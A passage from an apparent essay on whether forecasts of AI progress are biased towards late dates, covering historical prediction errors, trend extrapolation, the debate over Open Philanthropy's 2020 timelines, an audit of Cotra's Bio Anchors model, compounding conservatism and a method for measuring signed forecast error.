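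One problem with adding some years to every forecast date is that the history of AI hype is less repetitive than people remember. Karnofsky cites a review for Open Philanthropy which found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks.

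A tally of failed predictions is also biased if it's made before the event happens. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so the only predictions that could have failed by then were those with dates that were too early. If ten forecasters name 1995, 2005 and so on up to 2085, and the true date is 2040, five are too early and five are too late, so the group has no bias. But someone checking in 2012 would find two failures, both too early, and conclude that AI forecasters are always too optimistic.

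Famous predictions that proved too late don't settle the matter either. Two years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, Wilbur Wright predicted in a dejected moment that powered flight would take a thousand years. The *New York Times* later said a million, about two months before the brothers flew. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of a 2025 book on AI risk, recounts this story. It shows that confident predictions of slow progress can be badly wrong, but neither this anecdote nor Moravec's case establishes how often forecasts err in either direction.

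A forecaster also has to choose which past cases to use for comparison. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) shows how much this choice can change the estimated probability that AI will kill everyone. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a probability near 0%. But in about a dozen cases a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human-like one, and by his count wiped it out each time, which suggests near 100%. Neither estimate is very informative without an argument that its comparison is the right one.

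Base rates of error in past forecasts are evidence and belong in the best estimate. They justify moving its centre when the past forecasts cover a similar subject and look a similar distance ahead, and when enough time has passed for errors in both directions to show. Predictions of benchmark scores on a fixed date meet these conditions, but predictions of human-level AI mostly don't yet. For predictions of human-level AI, Armstrong and Sotala's collection mainly supports giving a wider range.

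### Trends that nobody can explain

Most forecasts of AI capabilities extend past trends. A sceptic may object that nobody is justified in extending a trend without knowing what caused it. The philosopher Toby Ord lists 14 common mistakes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, including extending trends with no clear finish line and assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate.

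A company whose annual revenue is $30 billion and triples every year would outgrow today's world economy within eight years, so its growth will slow before then.

A sceptic who refuses to extend a trend still has to make a forecast. Predicting that next year's score will equal this year's means predicting that the trend ends today, which also needs a cause. If the forecaster knows nothing about what causes the trend to continue or end, and has no reason to think the present moment is special, a crude rule gives t/(t + s) as the chance that a trend t years old will last at least another s years. By this rule, a seven-year-old trend has an 88% chance of lasting at least one more year, 70% for three, 50% for seven and 41% for ten.

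For a forecast three years ahead, then, the median is still the full extension of the trend, with a long tail of slower outcomes below it. For a forecast ten years ahead, the median falls to what seven more years of growth would produce. Ignorance about causes mostly widens short-range forecasts and also lowers the centre of long-range ones. (The technical problems with AI trend lines are a separate matter, and so are the cases where the cause is known.)

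Assuming slower progress by default accounts only for the ways a trend can stop, but trends can also speed up. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander notes that METR's time horizons started to grow faster around 2024.

That essay also describes how Ajeya Cotra handled thin evidence in her 2020 forecast. She needed to know how quickly better algorithms were reducing the computation required to train a given AI system. Her main source was one paper on image classifiers, in which the requirement halved about every 16 months. She suspected that narrow tests like these overstate progress, so she lengthened the halving time to two to three and a half years. Alexander uses a later estimate of a threefold gain every year, which is a halving time of under eight months.

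Cotra gave reasons for the adjustment, so it wasn't pure caution. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that some readers might want to adjust it the other way. Her slowest value, 42 months, was 2.6 times the measured one. Extending her range by the same factor in the other direction would have lowered its bottom end to about six months and included the later estimate.

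### The cost of a false alarm

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people after heavy promotion. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong". For *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025), Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety. Their critics had understood them to be predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon, but many denied that an early date had ever been essential to their case. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case "isn't about imminence".

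Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that early claims about human-level AI could lead people to disbelieve later ones when it really arrives. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposes deciding in advance that if the world in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, people who warn of catastrophe should pause and reconsider.

Even if all this is true, it may not help us predict when AI will reach a given capability, because a forecaster's risk of embarrassment doesn't affect how quickly AI developers work.

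False alarms may not always be a good reason to trust later warnings less. Alexander, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), imagines a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg, and later 500 mg, and is wrong each time, so the patient stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The warnings were reasonable because the danger rose with the dose.

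Alexander does think that if the danger isn't rising, a listener should start from a fixed probability and lose trust in anyone who keeps giving a much higher one. How quickly trust should fall depends on the probability the person gave. Suppose a listener is undecided between a forecaster who sees a danger and one who sees practically none. If the worried forecaster gives a 2% chance on each of three occasions and nothing happens, the listener's trust in them should fall from 50% to 48.5%. If they said 90% each time, it should fall to 0.1%.

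Real audiences rarely do this calculation, and many remember only a headline. In the comments on his late-2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complains that titling the scenario *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility for short-term gains. One of the scenario's authors replied that they would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication, and that another option had been "What Superintelligence Looks Like". A different title would have protected the authors' reputation without changing any of their probabilities.

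The credibility argument only supports stating a forecast more carefully, with a probability for each year and a note on what would count as a miss, not moving the central estimate or even widening the range.

Forecasters who worry about how an audience will react can also withhold an estimate entirely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality because they thought the news would draw others into AI without convincing them of the risks. Another comment suggests publishing a hash of such beliefs, which is a short code computed from a text that lets the writer prove later what the text was without revealing it now. This would at least have left a record for scoring.

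### Uncertainty about dates runs both ways

Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He was mainly responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility like every other imagined future. Alexander says that people had long used the same reasoning to argue that because nobody knows when advanced AI will come, it won't come soon.

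If the median forecast stays the same, greater uncertainty makes both very early and very late arrival of AI more likely, so it doesn't justify assuming either a late date or an early one. For example, suppose a forecast has a median of ten years from now and a 68% range of about 6.7 to 15 years. If the uncertainty is symmetrical in ratio terms (a lognormal distribution), there is about a 1% chance that AI arrives within four years and about a 1% chance that it takes more than 25. If the forecaster becomes less certain and widens the 68% range to between 4 and 25 years without moving the median, both chances rise to 16%.

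Alexander's rule for ignorance is less convincing. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% probability. But a forecaster can't give 50% to both "AI will do this by 2030" and "AI will do this by 2040" without ruling out that AI will first do it between those dates. Alexander makes a similar objection to people who list a hundred possible futures and give each 1%. Uncertainty alone doesn't determine a probability, so someone who predicts a late date needs another reason for it.

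### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's dates

Open Philanthropy offers the best-documented example of the harm a slow forecast may do. In a late-2025 post, Yudkowsky alleges that in 2020 the organisation's position centred on a median of about 30 years to human-level AI, and that its staff put the chance of AI ruin below 10%. He believes that these views controlled its funding and that it publicly promoted them over better ones. He compares the organisation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within the week while someone else is trying to fill the lifeboats.

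There is less disagreement about the dates than the tone suggests. A researcher who knew the organisation well agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of its view in about 2020. Karnofsky, who oversaw its AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, replied that he now puts the probability at more than 50% by about 2031, and that his old view may well count as bad. He added that very few people had made equally specific statements that turned out better.

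The forecast dates may not have determined how the organisation spent its money. Karnofsky's reply distinguishes good predictions from good decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy a share, and hedge the unwanted risks, without working out the full distribution of its future price. Karnofsky thought that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was more than enough to justify urgent action, and he considered what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had publicly said in 2016 that his probability of over 10% by 2036 was important to how highly the organisation prioritised AI. The commenter argued that the staff would have funded very different work if they had assumed that AI was more than 30 years away and done what was best on that assumption.

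Yudkowsky answered that money given on the view that AI is "probably decades away, but just in case" tends to fund harmful papers, partly because researchers know what their funder wants to hear. He had no estimate of how much of the harm came from this and how much from the choice of whom to fund. On the evidence in the exchange, the replies are more convincing about funding. The organisation acted on the earlier dates in its forecast, as a planner who fears being unprepared should.

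The public effect of the number is harder to judge. Karnofsky had tried to limit it with a November 2021 essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In it, he mainly argued for the claim in the title, and he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's report. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled her estimate as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on.

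Daniel Kokotajlo built on Cotra's model by changing the inputs he disagreed with in the spreadsheet, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky thought this showed that forecasters start with an intuition and then choose inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be partly right, but a model that produces either 2030 or 2050 depending on disputed inputs is a poor basis for a single, slow headline forecast.

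Yudkowsky suspected that superforecasters had given their funder, Open Philanthropy, the low probabilities it wanted. A commenter replied by comparing forecasts of the cost of the largest AI training runs. Cotra's 2020 report predicted runs costing $1 billion in 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 predicted only $35 million for 2024 and $100 million for 2030. Forecasters trying to agree with Open Philanthropy would have given much higher figures, so sincere underestimation is the better explanation.

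### When correcting hype misleads

Researchers who are tired of exaggeration may try to balance it by stressing what AI systems can't do. Samuel Bowman, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), argues that language technology researchers had done this so often that they spread many misleading or false claims about the technology's limits. For example, they cited failures of older, weaker systems as if the best systems still had them. Bowman warns that this damages the field's credibility, including on present harms such as biased screening of job applicants, and leaves people less prepared for larger effects later.

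So credibility can be lost by claiming too little as well as too much, which weakens the false-alarm argument further.

Underclaiming distorts a forecast at its starting point. If the time horizon doubles every six months, a forecaster who relies on failures observed a year ago starts at a quarter of the true value. Every later value is also too low by a factor of four, even if the assumed growth rate is correct. The reaction to GPT-5 had a similar fault, since one disappointing release is weak evidence of the pace of progress over several years. Lovely notes that GPT-5 still set new records on benchmarks.

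Hype can be harmful, but the way to correct an inflated claim is to replace it with an accurate one. A forecaster who instead lowers a forecast to offset hype needs to know how much the claim was inflated.

### Older disputes over chemicals and the climate

In 1994 a committee of the US National Research Council published a report on how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should estimate cancer risks. Its members disagreed about what to assume where the science had gaps, and two appendices set out the opposing positions. In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Adam Finkel (1994) wanted the agency to judge each default assumption by two equally important standards: whether it was scientifically plausible and whether it was conservative, by which Finkel meant that it tended to protect public health under uncertainty. Roger McClellan and Warner North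 replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They preferred the best available science and central estimates to what they saw as more conservative value judgments.

The US government objected to this kind of caution in its 1990 Regulatory Program. According to the Cato Institute, it complained that worst-case assumptions could overstate risks by several orders of magnitude, hid a choice that belonged to officials, and distorted priorities. The complaint about priorities applies well to AI. Suppose a forecaster expects dangerous hacking ability in 2030 and dangerous biological ability in 2032, then adds five years to the first date and one to the second. The published dates would be 2035 and 2033, and a government that trusted them would prepare for the biological danger first, even though the forecaster expects the hacking danger sooner.

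Reviews of old estimates can reveal this sort of caution. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, reports that every re-evaluation proposed up to that time, including those for arsenic and dioxin, had lowered the official risk figure, usually by a factor of about ten. If analysts can tell in advance which way the next revision will go, they should revise their estimates now. Forecasts of advanced AI have also mostly moved one way, towards earlier dates, across the surveys, markets and models that Sarma and colleagues reviewed. This is a reason to look for a slow bias, but it doesn't prove one, because surprising news can also move every forecast in the same direction.

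Defaults can also outlive their reasons. Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001), in *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions*, trace the EPA's practice to unusual conditions in the early 1970s. (McClellan had led a chemical industry research institute, and the other two were lawyers at a private firm, so they weren't neutral.)

The direction of caution in the chemical debate doesn't carry over. Finkel's caution, like the nuclear engineers', errs towards overestimating danger, so it can't justify assuming slower AI progress by default.

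Climate science is closer to the AI case, because the cautious estimate in climate science was the less alarming one. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues examined the charge that climate scientists exaggerate. They found some overestimates but concluded that the scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much. They suggested that scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation make researchers prefer less dramatic results.

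In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out future rapid changes in ice flow, such as a possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, because scientists couldn't yet model them well. The panel disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the range would have treated an unknown contribution as zero. A forecast of AI capabilities that omits the effect of AI on AI research also leaves out a contribution of unknown size.

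On Brysse and colleagues' explanation, a field can also lean towards undramatic forecasts without any member deliberately making their own more cautious, so asking forecasters whether they added a margin won't always reveal the bias. But the cases were selected, so they don't show how common this bias is, even in climate science. AI forecasters also face an opposite pressure that climate scientists mostly don't, because companies building AI gain investors and customers when people expect rapid progress.

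## Finding the cautious assumptions inside a model

A forecaster who rejects slow progress as a default can still publish a date that is biased late. The date may come from a model with a dozen inputs, each with a value that someone had to choose. Most of these choices are small and have a sensible reason, so it's easy to miss their combined effect on the date.

### How to audit a model

1. List every input, including the constants and the effects that the author left out. Leaving out an effect is the same as setting it to zero.
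2. Ask of each input whether it is the author's best estimate. If the author can't answer, compare the value with the evidence behind it, and look for words such as "conservatively", "at least" and "to be safe".
3. Write down the direction, size and reason for every gap between the evidence and the input. An adjustment that corrects a known flaw in the evidence belongs in a best estimate. One that has no reason except caution doesn't.
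4. Rerun the model without the cautious adjustments, first removing them one at a time and then all together.

The third step also has to cover adjustments towards faster progress. An auditor who looks only for assumptions that slow the forecast will miss those that speed it up, and the "corrected" date will be too early. Authors who audit their own models should also write down the inputs before they run anything. Otherwise they may keep adjusting until the date looks reasonable, and no later auditor could tell those adjustments from honest ones.

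### How caution compounds

Suppose a forecaster estimates the effective compute behind the best AI system of 2030 by multiplying five inputs. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The inputs are independent and equally uncertain on a log scale. To be cautious, the forecaster sets each input at a low value that the real figure has an 80% chance of exceeding. The real effective compute then has about a 97% chance of exceeding the estimate, rather than 80%.

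Let s be the standard deviation of each input's logarithm. In a normal distribution, the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations from the middle, so the five adjustments add up to 5 × 0.84s, or 4.2s. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √5 × s, or 2.24s. The result is 4.2/2.24 = 1.88 standard deviations from the middle, which is the 97th percentile.

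If each of the five slow values is 20% below its best estimate, their product is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33% of the best estimate for the product. A real 80% bound on the product would be 61% of that best estimate.

Environmental risk analysts call this compounding conservatism. Its strength depends on how many inputs there are and whether their errors are correlated.

| Inputs set at their slow-side 80th percentile | Percentile of the result if inputs are independent | Percentile if each pair has a correlation of 0.5 |
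|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80th | 80th |
| 2 | 88th | 83rd |
| 3 | 93rd | 85th |
| 5 | 97th | 86th |
| 10 | 99.6th | 87th |

Errors in some inputs to AI forecasting models are probably correlated. If investors become more excited than expected, companies can both buy more chips and hire more people to improve algorithms. So the middle column overstates the problem for many real models.

A single cautious input looks harmless. If the forecaster sets one of the five inputs cautiously and leaves the other four at their medians, the result is only at the 65th percentile. If five people were each responsible for one input, each could defend a cautious choice by pointing to its small effect.

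Combining extreme values for several inputs can also make a range too wide. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) fed forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk into a well-known model of AI timelines. Its slowest case combined forecasters' pessimistic 5% values for hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and its fastest case combined the three optimistic 5% values. It treated the two results as equivalent to a 90% interval, which is right only if the three inputs are perfectly correlated. If they are independent and equally uncertain, the interval covers about 99.6%.

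These percentiles all describe the forecaster's own beliefs. If the forecaster's medians imply progress that is too fast, several cautious adjustments may happen to bring the result closer to the truth. The compounding of these adjustments shows that the result isn't the forecaster's best estimate, but only outside evidence can show that it is wrong.

### The structure of Bio Anchors

The model that Hadshar reran comes from Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors. It's a good case for an audit because Cotra published the spreadsheet and explained most of her choices, and later researchers have measured several of the inputs.

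*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the basic method of Cotra's report to Moravec's forecast for 2010, which he moved to 2040 in 1999. Moravec matched computers to the brain's speed, while Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train the system and when a developer could afford it. Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report that the model treats computation as the key bottleneck, which lets a forecaster work with something measurable.

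Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. She estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Since nobody knew, she based her estimate on six comparisons with biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | Total room for improvement |
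|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of brain activity | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100× |
| Information in the human genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000× |
| All animal brains since evolution began producing them | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000× |

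The last 10% of the weight covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. OpenAI's GPT-3, then the largest well-known language model, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Reaching the anchor with the most weight would therefore take between 10¹¹ and 10¹² times as many operations.

Falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms would close the gap. The model's probability for each year is the share of the spread of possible computation requirements that a developer can afford that year. Cotra's best-guess inputs gave about 46% by 2050, and she named 2050 as her median. She also gave the most conservative and most aggressive views she thought someone could plausibly hold.

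| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The conservative median is 40 years after the best guess, while the aggressive one is only ten years before it. The model would produce some of this asymmetry even without a bias towards late dates. Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would rise to about 1% of the largest economy's output and then grow only as fast as that economy. After that point, each additional order of magnitude of training compute takes much longer to reach.

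In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra said she had concentrated on the structure and that many inputs "aren't pinned down well". She also asked readers not to spread the key graphs without their context.

### What an audit of Bio Anchors finds

The main adjustments and omissions point in both directions.

| Assumption | Effect on the date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, though the main source found 16 months | Later | Narrow tests may overstate progress |
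| Algorithms can improve only 100 to 100,000 times | Later, if they improve quickly | Judgement about each anchor |
| Computation per dollar in 2020 | Later | Older chip, rental prices, low utilisation |
| Training runs don't get longer | Later | Simplification |
| AI doesn't speed up AI research | Later | Outside the model |
| Computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, though the recent trend was slower | Earlier | The older, faster trend had lasted longer |
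| A developer who can afford the computation can build the system | Earlier | Simplification |

The third row combines three assumptions that compound. Cotra used a 2018 chip, but one released in late 2020 gave two to three times as much computation per dollar. She used rental prices, but large companies pay a third to a half as much. She also assumed that developers used about a third of their chips' capacity, which later rose to perhaps a half. She corrected all three in 2022, and together the corrections raise computation per dollar more than ninefold (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). At her own rate of hardware progress, that equals eight years of falling prices. Nothing in her account suggests that she chose any of the three to be cautious. The newer chip came out almost immediately after her report, and a third was in line with what developers were achieving when she wrote it.

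Omitting AI research feedback mattered more. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors in which AI systems help to improve later systems. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

However, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research points out in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that the model predicts when a developer could train the system. Engineering it, training it and waiting for it to transform the economy might take up to four more years. Correcting only the assumptions that make the forecast too late would leave out this delay.

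### Splitting the error on algorithms

Alexander's retrospective blames algorithmic progress above everything else. Its figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 compared Davidson's inputs with newer estimates by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch's estimate was 3.0 times. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, against 10.7 in the newer figures. At the expected rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At the newer rate they take about 12. (Other published figures for Davidson's model are further apart, at about 2.5 and 12 times a year, which would give 30 years and 11.)

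Cotra wrote that she had taken existing estimates of how long it takes for the computation needed for a task to halve, and tried to "shade them upward", meaning towards longer halving times. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured the computation each needed to match the oldest one. The newest needed 44 times less, which gives a halving time of 16 months, or efficiency growth of 1.7 times a year. The same researchers found a halving time of 13 months in software for a kind of mathematical optimisation, and an older survey of six fields suggested anything from 13 to 36 months.

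The forecast's model used a value of 1.3, the source study found 1.7, and the later estimate is 3.0. The table makes the corrections one at a time.

| Inputs | Algorithms, growth per year | Raw computation, growth per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.3× | 2.8× | 21.6 |
| Shading removed | 1.7× | 2.8× | 18.0 |
| Later estimate for algorithms | 3.0× | 2.8× | 13.1 |
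| Later estimate for computation too | 3.0× | 3.6× | 11.7 |

On a log scale, the miss on algorithms is ln(3.0/1.3) = 0.84. The step from 1.3 to 1.7 accounts for 0.26 of that 0.84, or 31%. The other 69% comes from relying on a study that measured the wrong thing. Shading explains 24% of the total miss on effective compute, the choice of source explains 53%, and spending, prices and the length of training runs explain the remaining 23%.

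The split is rough because the 1.3 stands in for six different halving times. For the medium-task anchor, where Cotra used two years, shading explains only 23% of the miss. Critics also argue that Epoch's later estimate is too high because Epoch confused making existing models cheaper with making new, larger models better. If algorithms improved twofold each year, shading would explain 60% of the miss. So the conclusion that shading was the smaller part depends on Epoch's estimate being roughly right.

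Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress reveals another assumption that delays the forecast. For the medium-task anchor, Cotra allowed algorithms to improve a thousandfold in total. At 1.3 times a year, they would improve only about 300-fold in 22 years, so the limit has no effect. At 3.0 times a year, they reach it in a little over six years. After that, only growth in raw computation can close the remaining gap, and the crossing takes about 16 years instead of the 12 it would take without the limit. Changing only the growth rate in the spreadsheet would therefore give less than the full correction, which is why the audit ends by removing the adjustments together as well as separately.

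### Was the shading caution?

Cotra had specific doubts about narrow tests. Researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, but nobody could do that for transformative AI, because nobody had built it. Progress would have to carry over from other tasks, and transformative AI might need advances in vision, language and movement at once. These are claims about the world, so by the audit's standard they could belong in a best estimate.

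These assumptions turned out to adjust the forecast in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary by a factor of ten between tasks, and that it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings. By 2019, matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task, while training the most advanced models was a hard one with much more room for improvement.

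Cotra gave less support for the size of the adjustment than for its direction. She gave no formula, and Hadshar's best guess was that she had multiplied the halving time by about 1.7. Cotra did say that there was "massive room for judgment".

If Cotra had been cautious on principle, her other inputs should also lean towards slow progress, but some lean towards fast progress. She assumed that chip prices would fall faster than the recent trend, and that a developer would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, far more than the tournament's superforecasters expected. Her judgement about narrow tests therefore looks like one she had reasons for but got wrong because she spent too little time on it. Asking her for the best argument that narrow tests understate progress might have helped more than telling her not to be conservative.

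A less charitable explanation is that Cotra thought a date in the 2050s sounded respectable, and would have changed some other input to compensate if the figure for algorithms had been right. She had room to do this. When she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she changed several assumptions, including what an AI system would have to do to count as transformative, and she attributed most of the changes to more thought and conversation rather than to events. She also admitted that she had an incentive to update too slowly, since a large change would make her earlier work look worse. But hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had few other numbers to pick from. The inputs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

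Cotra's forecast has not failed yet. Alexander judges it about twenty years too late for human-level AI, but its formal target was an economy growing at 20% or 30% a year, and some forecasters still defend a median in the 2040s for that. The retrospective evaluates her inputs, while the arrival date is still unknown.

### Rerunning the models

According to Alexander, putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model moves its forecast to 2030. But Crox made two changes, and the new growth rates were the less dramatic one. On their own, they moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

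The other change was to the starting point. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model ties the share of tasks that AI can automate to effective compute, so this estimate cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². That change alone gave a date of 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. The headline date of 2030 is an average over three scenarios. The 2.5% is a judgement based on little hard evidence, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. So better measurements of growth bring the date forward by about five years, and the rest of the shift depends on how useful one thinks the AI of 2024 was.

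Crox openly compounds several cautious assumptions in the slow scenario. It starts from 1% of research tasks, widens the gap between partial and full automation a hundredfold, cuts algorithmic growth to 1.5 times a year and lets the growth of computation fall to the same rate. Full automation still arrives in the mid-2030s. Crox calls the scenario "very conservative", which makes clear that it is not a best estimate. It is a useful bound for readers who accept Davidson's way of linking computation to automation.

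Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model about two years after she published it. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which is faster than Cotra had assumed. He also assumed that a transformative system would need about a third of the brain's computation, where Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's computation, and he gave less weight to the genome and evolution anchors. These changes moved the median forecast from about 2052 to 2036. He says he collected his disagreements before he knew which way they would move the date. At least one moved it later, because he thought computing costs would take 2.8 years to halve rather than 2.5.

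Hadshar's rerun with the superforecasters' inputs instead moved the median later, to about 2090. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with a halving time of 1.6 years, although their question covered only image classification. But they expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5, and this difference mattered most. Even their most aggressive inputs gave only a 32% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

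Anyone who quotes a date from Cotra's model should therefore say whose inputs produced it.

### Fixed inputs and misleading sensitivity tests

Hobbhahn's main complaint about the method was that Cotra used single fixed numbers for the rates of progress in algorithms and computing prices. He wanted distributions that could change over time. Fixed rates leave out uncertainty about those rates, so the model gives too little probability to dates far from the middle of the forecast.

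Fixing the growth rate at a single value leaves out more of the probability of early dates than of late ones. Growth of 1.3 times a year is a halving time of about 2.6 years. Suppose the true halving time is equally likely to be double or half that. In the twelve-order calculation, doubling it moves the crossing from 21.6 years to 24.0, which is 2.4 years later, and halving it moves the crossing to 17.9, which is 3.7 years earlier. A fixed value can therefore make a forecast look more cautious about early dates than its author is. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

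A sensitivity analysis is supposed to reveal which cautious assumptions matter. The analyst varies each input to see how far the result moves, then spends more time on the inputs that move it most. Cotra did this informally, by discussing which inputs were most important and giving readers a spreadsheet to experiment with. But if the analyst varies an input only within the author's range, any mistake in that range carries over into the analysis. Across Cotra's range for the algorithmic halving time, from 2 to 3.5 years, the crossing time changes by just two and a half years, which makes the input look unimportant. If the range instead starts at eight months, half of what her main source had found, the crossing time changes by more than nine years.

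The range of values tested for an input should include the unadjusted evidence and extend some way beyond it on both sides. It should be widest for the inputs the author knows least about, and Cotra told her readers which input she knew least about.

Errors in growth rates also deserve more attention than errors in starting values. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which is written as a dialogue, an imaginary Moravec says that tenfold errors in his estimates of computer speed and brain speed would shift his date by only about seven years, even if both went in the same direction. When effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, a tenfold error in a starting value shifts the forecast by 1.8 years, however far away the target is. An error in the growth rate shifts it more the further away the target is. Assuming that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3.0 delays the forecast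 date by about two years if the target is three orders of magnitude away, and by eight and a half years if it is twelve.

Alexander even says that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. This holds only for the average, where the high and low anchors offset each other. The short-task and long-task anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap of more than twelve years at the expected growth rate, and Hadshar warns that the model is very sensitive to this input. The anchors distorted the final forecast little because Cotra spread probability across them. She didn't do the same for algorithms, and every value she entered was slower than the rate in the main study she had read.

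## Measuring bias in forecasts that have resolved

Although auditing a model can show that its date isn't the author's best estimate, only outcomes can show which way forecasts err. Nobody can score Cotra's forecast of 2050 yet, but many shorter-term forecasts of AI progress have resolved. They show how to measure bias and how easy it is to mismeasure.

### What a constant shift does to calibration

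Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of about 60% next year, and this belief is well calibrated and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. To be careful, the forecaster shifts the whole distribution down by half a standard deviation before publishing it, so the published median is 55%.

| Published percentile | How often outcomes should exceed it | How often they do |
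|---|---|---|
| 10th | 90% | 96% |
| 25th | 75% | 88% |
| 50th | 50% | 69% |
| 75th | 25% | 43% |
| 90th | 10% | 22% |

The published 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the published median but only 0.78 above the true median, so a normally distributed outcome exceeds it 22% of the time.

The shift lowers the share of outcomes inside the published 80% ranges only from 80% to 75%, so a reader who checks only that share would barely notice it. The direction of the misses reveals the shift, because almost six outcomes land above the range for every one below it.

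The shift also lowers the forecaster's logarithmic score, which for a continuous quantity is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a normal distribution, the score is a constant minus (x − m)²/(2σ²), where x is the outcome, m the forecast's centre and σ its standard deviation. The outcome's average squared distance is σ² from the true centre and σ² + (σ/2)², or 1.25σ², from a centre half a standard deviation away. The shift therefore lowers the score by an average of (1.25 − 1)/2 = 0.125 nats per question (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). A shift twice as large would lower it by four times as much.

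A loss of 0.125 nats is hard to detect because it varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average score gap between this forecaster and an unshifted one would take about 64 questions to reach twice its standard error, while the forecaster's average signed error would take about 16. Measuring signed error is therefore a better way to look for bias than comparing scores.

### A measuring procedure

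1. Fix the set of questions before looking at the outcomes, and decide which groups of questions to analyse separately.
2. Choose a scale for each kind of question: log-odds for benchmark scores, and ratios for revenue and waiting times.
3. Compute the signed error on each question.
4. Compare the average error with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of the number of questions.
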